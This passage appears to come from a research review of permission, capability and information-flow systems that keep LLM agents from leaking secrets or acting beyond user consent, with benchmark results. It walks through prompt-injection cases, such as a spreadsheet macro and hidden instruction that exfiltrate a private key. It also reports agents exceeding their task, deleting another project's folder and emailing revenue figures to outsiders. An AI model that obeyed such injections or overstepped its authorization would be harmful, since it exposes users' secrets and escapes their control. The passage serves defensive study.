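A function with an empty capture set, written String -> String, is pure. It can compute a result but cannot print, write to a file or use the network.

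The compiler compares capture sets by inclusion, as effect systems compare effects, but a capture set names individual objects, so {*f*} covers only one file, whereas the effect "write" covers every file.

TACIT uses this to protect sensitive files. It returns their contents in a wrapper called Classified, which has a method, map, that applies a function to the hidden contents and wraps the result again. The method accepts only pure functions. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the sales assistant to submit this program, adapted from one that an agent wrote in the tests of Odersky and colleagues:

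```
requestFileSystem("/home") {
  val key = readClassified("/home/private-key.txt")
  key.map { text => println(text) }
}
```

The first line requests access to a folder for the duration of the block, and the second reads the private key into a wrapper. The third line would print the key, which would put it into the language model's context. Printing needs the capability for input and output, so the compiler infers that the function in the third line has the capture set {io}. The method requires the empty set, which does not contain io, so the compiler rejects the program before it opens any files. If the third line computed the length of the key instead, the program would compile, but the length would stay in a wrapper.

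Code could evade the check by hiding a capability from its type, so the compiler also bans unchecked type conversions and reflection (looking up methods by name at run time).

The wrapper also prevents some implicit flows, including one that ConLeash does not prevent. The assistant could write a pure function that chooses a brochure based on the confidential credit list, but the function would return its choice wrapped, and an email tool that takes an ordinary file name could not accept it.

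Only code with an access capability can unwrap, or declassify, the data, and the agent does not have one. Before the agent could quote a price from a protected price list, a person or trusted program with this capability would have to unwrap the price.

An agent can still leak a secret by making a pure function's running time depend on it, and the compiler doesn't check commands that the agent launches outside Scala. There are machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that the restricted language as a whole provides the intended guarantees.

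The TACIT tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on a software project that included a folder of secrets. Each model received 120 combinations of an ordinary task and a hidden instruction, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets, openly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Ten of these 13 leaks came from the users' own requests, so the tests are better evidence that the wrapper protects against users who ask for secrets than against prompt injection, which these models mostly resisted without it.

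The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, though Odersky and colleagues suspect that limits on time and turns explain part of the difference. MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it.

### Permissions as the names in scope

TACIT checks each program an agent submits. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer leave gaps in an ordinary program for a model to fill. Where the program needs a list of brochures, for example, the developer writes a request in English and specifies the type of the result. When the running program reaches that gap, the model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had written it there.

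The generated code can use only the variables, functions and capabilities that are in scope at that point. The scope therefore acts as a C-list, and the developer can give each gap a different scope. If any part of the code fails the check, none of it runs, so a rejected action cannot leave a task half done.

Generated code also cannot keep a capability for later. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a program provides a file-reading capability for the duration of a block. The compiler accepts code that reads a file and returns the text, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files, because that function would carry the capability out of the block.

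However, text carries no capability, so if the assistant reads the private key as ordinary text in one block, code in a later block that has both that text and a network capability in scope can send the key. The developer has to put the key in a wrapper, as well as give each phase of a task its own capabilities, to prevent the two-step leak that the employee's two approvals failed to stop.

LACUNA can use TACIT's wrapper and makes it more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for processing a secret before anyone knows what the secret contains. In LACUNA, that function can call a second, trusted model on the user's own machine, which reads the secret and writes code to suit it. The compiler requires this code to be pure too, so the trusted model cannot leak the secret even if the secret contains a hidden instruction to do so.

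Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo with two models from 2025. Each row covers roughly 950 trials, and the percentages are the shares of user tasks completed.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
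| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

The one successful attack on TACIT is arguably an error in the benchmark. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another, and the benchmark checks only whether the other hotel's name appears. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. This is generous for the workspace tasks, of which CaMeL completed 81.4% with o4-mini-high.

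Zhao and colleagues link the attacks that succeeded against LACUNA to a limit of the method, which is that a hidden instruction can still make the model misuse a capability its task requires. If the sales assistant needs to email customers and holds a capability for emailing anyone, the compiler will accept a program that emails the brochure to 5,000 strangers.

The effect of writing Scala on task success varies widely. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On the same benchmark, deepseek-v4-flash solved 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. A loss of 14 points would matter to most companies, though Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par". A weaker model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, solved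 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it, and the compiler rejected 89% of the code it wrote for one group of tasks.

### Intersecting capabilities with the task

Most agents call tools directly, so a compiler has no program to check. Zhang's system, Agent libOS, checks each operation as it happens. It is for agents that change while they run, by loading new skills, writing new tools or starting other agents. None of these changes gives an agent authority over anything that already exists. For example, a new email tool lets the assistant request to send an email, but the system still decides whether to allow it.

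An operation needs a capability and approval by a policy or a person. It must also fall under a ceiling that the system's operator sets for the task, and fit within a budget. If *C* is the set of operations the capabilities cover and *M* is the set the ceiling allows, the agent can perform at most the operations in *C* ∩ *M*.

The ceiling makes it safer to reuse broad capabilities. The assistant might have a standing capability for the employee's whole mailbox, but the ceiling could limit it to reading one enquiry and sending a reply while it answers that enquiry. Even a generous ceiling does not create capabilities. The operator does not have to set a ceiling, but without one, later grants can give the agent more authority than it started with.

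Agent libOS checks information flow separately. It labels data by sensitivity and integrity, and the operator sets a sensitivity limit for each recipient. If a message exceeds the limit, the system may ask a person to release it. The release specifies the sender, the recipient, the exact contents and the versions of the files they came from. It works only once and expires at a deadline. Under a lasting ConLeash rule, an employee's approval of Monday's quote could also allow Thursday's draft contract to be sent. An Agent libOS release would cover only the quote, so she would have to approve each message over the limit.

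Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks without a language model. None of the 119 effects it allowed was unauthorized. A simple wrapper around the tools and a wrapper that asked for confirmation each let through 20 unauthorized effects. Zhang then removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the separation between agents' memories let through two unauthorized effects, and removing the rule that a copied agent gets no more authority than the original let through one. Removing the approval check let through none, so these tasks give little evidence that it matters. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent completed every task safely, but the runs covered only four kinds of work and a single model configuration.

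### When may a policy change by itself?

An operator cannot always foresee which permissions a task will need, so Progent, a 2025 system, lets the policy change during the task. As Zhang describes it, Progent checks calls against rules about tool names and arguments. It applies a policy change automatically if it can verify that the change only narrows the policy, and it requires approval for any expansion.

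Suppose a rule lets the assistant send email to any address. Once the employee says which customer she wants to answer, a new rule could limit the recipient to that customer's address. The new rule allows only calls that the old one already allowed, so it can take effect without asking for approval. A later proposal to add a second address would need approval. If a hidden instruction influences the proposed rules, the worst it can do without approval is make them too strict for the assistant to finish its work.

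Verifying that a change narrows a policy requires comparing whole policies, as Zelkova does, rather than one call with one approval. Rules about arguments work better than ConLeash's four components when the risk depends on a detail such as an amount. A rule can limit a refund to 50 euros, but ConLeash's order doesn't include amounts.

MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs permission hierarchies from the relationships among tool calls and looks in them for the right permission. In an email hierarchy, permission to manage a mailbox might cover sending, which might in turn cover writing drafts. An assistant that only needs to write drafts should get the lowest of these permissions. But the hierarchy may have no permission that fits the task exactly. If the only permission that covers both reading and labelling messages also covers deleting them, an assistant that needs to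 read and label must also receive the right to delete, as in Sandhu's example of a selection with missing joins.

### Forbidden combinations

Narrowed permissions can still be unsafe in combination. Suppose the assistant may read every file in /project/ and email anyone. It delegates part of its work to a second agent, which may read only the price list and email only one customer. The second agent has far less authority, but it can still send that customer the price list.

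Muruaga's scopes forbid certain pairs of actions for this purpose. The system records which types of action have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome, such as a leak of confidential data. If the outcome requires both actions of a forbidden pair, the system has already recorded the first when the agent requests the second, so it refuses the second. The proof assumes that the system checks requests one at a time, that the list stays fixed during the session, and that every prohibited outcome requires at least one of the listed pairs. The guarantee depends mostly on the last condition, because someone has to think of every pair.

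Some attacks need more than two steps. An agent could read a confidential file, copy it into a new file, and send the copy through an internal channel that the attacker can read. Ordinary work may require each pair of these actions, so the system can also forbid longer sequences of actions in a particular order.

Unlike taint labels, forbidden pairs work without tracking data. If reading confidential files and emailing outsiders form a forbidden pair, an assistant that has read the credit list cannot email a customer, so it cannot reveal anything through its choice of which brochure to send. As with a tainted context, this blocks harmless emails too. The order of the two actions doesn't matter, so an assistant that has emailed a customer cannot then read the credit list, even though the email cannot have contained anything from it. If a user's declared task requires both actions, it can lift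 the restriction in advance, but the restriction then offers no protection during that task.

The record starts afresh with each session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attack that was split between two sessions succeeded.

Muruaga first tested the pairs on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks, without running a model. With a complete list of pairs, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. Removing one pair let 39.9% of them through. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of the other attacks succeeded, because they needed only one action and the agent was allowed to perform it.

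A second test used AgentDojo and Claude Haiku 4.5. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the test did not require the model to follow an injection. It covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack. Without a defence, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data or money to the attacker succeeded, depending on the group of tasks. With the full system, which also compares each action with the declared task, none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroyed data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated it. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event.

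The protection lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated user approved the calls that required approval.

Muruaga also compared the system with Progent. No attack succeeded against either system. Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the workspace tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system. The comparison used handwritten Progent policies, so it provides little evidence of how well Progent updates its policies. Muruaga has not published the data from the Progent runs.

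### Inheriting authorization from earlier steps

Delegation narrows authority as it passes from one agent to another. Runtime Authorization Consistency applies a similar rule to the successive steps of one agent. Each call must be no more permissive than the authorization it inherits from the steps the system has already accepted. If the authorization after step *i* is *a*ᵢ, then

*a*ₙ ⊑ … ⊑ *a*₂ ⊑ *a*₁,

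and by transitivity the last step stays within the first authorization. An assistant that begins by handling one customer's enquiry could not work its way up, one small extension at a time, to the whole company's files.

This rules out gradual expansion, but not every harmful combination. If *a*₁ covers both reading the price list and emailing the customer, the assistant can do one after the other without exceeding *a*₁. Preventing the email would require narrowing the authorization once the assistant had read the prices, for example by removing the right to email outsiders. The rule would then have the same effect as a forbidden pair, and would likewise block harmless emails.

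### Risk estimates that can only restrict

AIRGuard lets a language model's risk estimate tighten a decision but never grant authority. The estimate may flag odd requests that fixed rules miss, but it may also be wrong or based on text an attacker wrote. If the rules allow the set of calls *P* and the estimator accepts the set *Q*, the agent can make only the calls in *P* ∩ *Q*. An attacker who gets the estimator to accept every call is still limited to *P*.

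Zhang likewise lets an optional classifier in Agent libOS refer a request to a person or prevent an automatic approval, but the classifier cannot make up for a missing permission.

In ConLeash, a language model may label calls to unfamiliar tools, and its labels can make existing rules cover more calls or fewer. The model grants no permission directly, but if it mislabels a sensitive file as untainted, an existing rule may cover a call that it would not cover with the correct label. Using the strictest possible labels and letting the model only add restrictions would avoid this, but would lead to more prompts.

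### Who sets the scope, and can it grow?

The systems differ most in where their scopes come from. In TACIT and LACUNA, a developer decides which capabilities the code can reach, and in Agent libOS an operator does. Developers and operators can think about the whole task in advance, but they may not know what a particular employee wants. ConLeash learns this from the employee's answers, so its scope normally grows with use. In the table, "history" means anything that happened earlier in the agent's work, except the grants themselves.

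| System | Who sets the scope | Can it widen? | What the system compares | Does history count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | developer of the capability library | only through requests the library offers | the capabilities that code uses with those its type allows | yes, protected data stays wrapped |
| LACUNA | developer of the surrounding program | only where the program brings more into scope | generated code with the names and capabilities in scope | only if the program wraps protected data |
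| Agent libOS | operator | only through a deliberate grant | an operation with capabilities and the task's ceiling; data labels with the recipient's limit | yes, through labels and budgets |
| Progent | author of the policy | yes, with approval | tool names and arguments with rules; a new policy with the old one | only through changes to the policy |
| Bounded Agents | operator and whoever starts the session | not within a session | an action with the scope, the declared task and forbidden combinations | yes, within a session |
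| Runtime Authorization Consistency | earlier accepted steps | no | a call with the authorization it inherits | yes |
| ConLeash | user, through prompts and prohibitions | yes, when the user approves more | a call's flow summary with consent rules | only through the taint label for sensitive data |

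## What do the tests of the risk lattice show?

A system whose permissions grow with use can fail by letting through a call that the user never approved, or by asking so often that she stops reading the prompts. Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on a benchmark of artificial sessions, on recordings of real ones, and with 16 volunteers.

### The benchmark

ConsentBench has 984 traces of 2 to 19 tool calls each, with 3,538 calls in total. A language model wrote the traces from the tool descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, and Li and colleagues reviewed them by hand. In 203 harmless traces, every call stays within what the user has approved. In 640 others, early calls establish a permission and a later one exceeds it, for example by deleting a file when the user has only allowed reading. In the remaining 141, a later call breaks a prohibition that the user set at the start. ConLeash must allow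 each call, refuse it or ask the user.

ConLeash gave the correct answer for 98.2% of the calls. It flagged all 1,440 calls that exceeded a permission and 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. The table shows its accuracy on single-server and multi-server traces. A trace counts as correct only if ConLeash gave the correct answer for every call in it.

| Traces | Calls correct, one server | Calls correct, several servers | Whole traces correct, one server | Whole traces correct, several servers |
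|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Exceeding a permission | 99.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Breaking a prohibition | 93.6% | 95.4% | 86.4% | 73.9% |
| All | 98.7% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 82.6% |

The unnecessary prompts in harmless traces came from inconsistent labels. The language model sometimes gave the second call to a tool a stricter label than the first, so the rule created from the first call did not cover the second. Most of the missed prohibitions had conditions that ConLeash cannot express. Enforcing "never add external attendees to calendar events", for instance, requires knowing which email domains belong to the company.

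### Where the correct answers came from

Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by describing each call with a flow summary and applying ConLeash's own decision rule to it. Whenever the rule required asking the user, a simulated user gave a lasting approval. In the test, ConLeash applied the same rule to flow summaries produced by its language model. If the two sets of summaries match, the answers must match, so the benchmark mainly measures how consistently the model translates calls into flow summaries.

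A fault in the decision rule would not lower the score. For example, the employee's approval of a backup script lets through a call that sends a sensitive file and also runs code, despite her ban on sending such files. The simulation would record "allow" as the correct answer, so ConLeash would be scored as correct for allowing the call.

Prohibitions are a partial exception. A simulation limited to the four components could not have identified an attendee as external, so the correct answer for that call presumably came from the model that wrote the trace or the people who reviewed it. ConLeash also had its highest error rate on traces with prohibitions.

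### Fifty recorded sessions

Six developers at two companies supplied recordings of 50 working sessions with VS Code Copilot, a programming assistant. Li and colleagues identified 291 boundary crossings among the sessions' 1,435 tool calls and replayed the sessions through several systems. ConLeash detected 278 of the crossings, or 95.5%. A system that grants lasting approval for a whole tool detected none, because it allows every later call to that tool.

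Auto mode, a setting of the programming agent Claude Code in which a language model decides which calls need attention, detected six crossings, or 2.1%. It is meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as deleting shared branches of code, and let routine ones through, so the 2.1% does not measure how well it does its own job. In one session, an agent working in the folder projectA deleted a folder in projectB. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary local file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only projectA. Li and colleagues call the two systems complementary.

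Li and colleagues labelled the crossings by their own definition of a boundary, so the developer did not necessarily object to every crossing. Perhaps the developer wanted the folder in projectB deleted.

The 95.5% detection rate also doesn't account for unnecessary prompts. A system that asked about all 1,435 calls would have detected every crossing, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of the other 1,144 calls ConLeash would have interrupted. On the benchmark, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls, but a language model wrote those calls from tool descriptions, and developers' real calls are probably less tidy.

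### When is the check safe?

The guarantees that Li and colleagues claim are about flow summaries, not the calls themselves. For the guarantees to extend to the calls, each summary has to cover everything its call can do. Let *B*(*c*) be the set of everything the call *c* can do, α(*c*) its flow summary, and γ(φ) the set of actions that a summary φ covers. The condition is

*B*(*c*) ⊆ γ(α(*c*)) for every call *c*.

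Suppose the user has approved φ′ and the call passes the check α(*c*) ⊑ φ′. If the order is correct, then γ(α(*c*)) ⊆ γ(φ′). If *B*(*c*) ⊆ γ(α(*c*)) also holds, then *B*(*c*) ⊆ γ(φ′), so everything the call can do is within what the user approved. If that second condition fails, the check shows only that the summary α(*c*) is within the approval.

The same condition is central to abstract interpretation, which analyses programs using descriptions of values rather than the values themselves. An analysis that describes a number as "between 0 and 10" is sound only if the number can never fall outside that range. "Between 0 and 1,000" would also be sound, but less useful. Likewise, when ConLeash compares a call with an approval, a summary of the call that is too broad causes an unnecessary prompt, and one that is too narrow can let the call through unnoticed.

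Suppose the employee has two rules:

- allow ⟨/project/sales/, context, {untainted}, {read}⟩;
- allow ⟨context, internet, {untainted}, {write}⟩.

A stranger sends an order form as a spreadsheet, and she saves it in the sales folder. The assistant opens it with a preview tool described only as displaying documents, but the tool also runs macros, small programs stored inside a document. This spreadsheet's macro copies the private key into the preview text. The assistant then follows an instruction in the form to email that text back.

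The summary of the first call should include the effect "execute", but the language model receives only the tool's description and the call's arguments, so it outputs {read}.

| | Summary includes "execute" | Summary leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Preview the order form | employee asked | allowed by the first rule |
| Taint of the context afterwards, if the preview runs | tainted | untainted |
| Email the text to the stranger | employee asked | allowed by the second rule |

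Because the effect is missing, ConLeash wrongly allows the preview and fails to apply its rule that the output of any call that executes code is tainted. The key therefore enters the context as harmless data, and a prohibition on sending sensitive data would not block the email.

ConsentBench could not reveal this fault, because the model that wrote its traces also worked from tool descriptions. That model would have recorded {read} as well, and the silent approval would have counted as correct.

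*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar translation against human labels. Three annotators recorded what each of 120 MCP tools could do. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, a language model matched the annotators' full set of action labels 69% of the time. Yan then simulated prohibiting each type of action, and the model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that should have been stopped. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs.

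These figures don't estimate ConLeash's error rate, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-risk tools and the model labelled whole tools rather than individual calls. The annotators saw only the tools' descriptions and input formats, so they would have missed the macros too.

### The cost of translating a call

ConLeash's language model takes 4.69 seconds to translate a call into a flow summary, and checking the summary against the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds. The recorded sessions averaged 29 calls, so translation would add more than two minutes to a session and the checks about a quarter of a second. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the translations in advance could bring the total close to 8.2 milliseconds per call.

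Storing a tool's labels would also make them consistent, which could prevent some of the unnecessary prompts on the benchmark. But a stored mistake would affect every later call to the tool. Each call's arguments would still need translating, although an ordinary program can work out which folder a path leads to.

### Sixteen users

In the user study, 16 people each completed six tasks by responding to recordings of an agent at work. They used ConLeash's prompts for three tasks and ordinary prompts, with the options "allow", "deny" and "always allow", for the other three. In four tasks, the agent went beyond the request. In one of these, the user asked the agent to email a project update to colleagues, and the agent also sent confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

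With ConLeash, 46.3% of the participants' decisions were lasting approvals limited to a particular scope, while with ordinary prompts, 13.3% were lasting approvals for a whole tool. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of the calls without prompting the user. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

People therefore seem willing to give lasting approvals when they can limit them. Li and colleagues argue that this made participants safer, because ConLeash asks again when a call exceeds the scope. But someone who chooses "allow once" at an ordinary prompt is also asked again. Any gain in safety depends on how people respond to prompts about harmful calls, and Li and colleagues do not report how often participants refused such calls with either type of prompt.

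Before the study, only three participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make the prompts stop. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.3%. The participants may have been more careful than usual during the study because a researcher was on a video call with them.

In three more tasks, participants wrote prohibitions in their own words and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

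### What people do with permission prompts

Earlier research on phones suggests that many people do not read or understand permission requests. Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, which the user could accept in full or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during a given installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

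Asking at the moment of use also has problems. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones for a week. Apps requested sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages, 213 times an hour per person, which is far too often to prompt the user each time. Asking only the first time would not work well either. Three quarters of all permission requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, so an approval given in one situation would often apply in a very different one.

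Wijesekera and colleagues also showed the participants 423 requests that apps had made while they were using their phones. The participants would have blocked 35% of these requests, most often because the request seemed unrelated to what the app was for. ConLeash cannot check for this mismatch because its flow summaries do not record the purpose of a call.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. These practitioners also considered whether an action fitted the task. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. This is a problem for ConLeash's method of merging several approvals into a broader rule. For example, an employee who approved access to two files just to dismiss the prompts has not shown that she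 wants the assistant to read the whole folder.

Yan's main experiment compared lasting rules with other ways of giving permission. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a language model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

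| | Decide on every action | Model reviews first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although they felt about as much in control as the others. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt.

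The study does not show that lasting rules cause people to approve more. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the one with model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study's categories were also much broader than ConLeash's scopes. But the results still affect how to interpret ConLeash's perfect score on calls that exceed a permission, because ConLeash would have asked the user about those calls, and even the most careful group in Yan's study approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

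Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users can barely see or control. In one of their tests, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had selected "Needs approval". They also checked 21 research proposals for three features: little work for the user, formally grounded rules, and enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances. None had all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. ConLeash, which was not among the 21, comes close to having all three, but its enforcement is only as consistent as the language model that writes the flow summaries.

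### What would a test with independent labels need?

A better test would label what each call does separately from whether the user wants it.

Testers could run a call in an isolated copy of the system and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. They could compare this record with the flow summary, counting missing effects separately from extra ones. This test could expose the preview tool only if a test document contained a macro. The soundness condition covers everything a call can do, but a record shows only what it did once, so testers would need varied and sometimes malicious inputs.

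Users would have to say which calls they want. As in Wijesekera and colleagues' study, testers could remind them what they were doing when a call was made and ask whether they would have stopped it. The testers should ask about calls that ConLeash allowed as well as those it flagged, without revealing its decision. Some questions should compare two calls with the same flow summary, only one of which fits the task. If users accept one and refuse the other, no rule based on the four components can get both right.

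The testers should also measure which actions finally go ahead, as Yan did, by counting the unwanted actions that were blocked and the necessary ones that were completed. The measurements would have to continue for weeks, because fatigue and stored rules build up over time.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend examining both what an agent does and what unauthorized effects remain possible. The employee's assistant might answer customers for a month without incident even though her stored rules would let it send a draft contract to any stranger who asked. At the end of the trial, testers could list actions that her rules allow and ask her which she would refuse.
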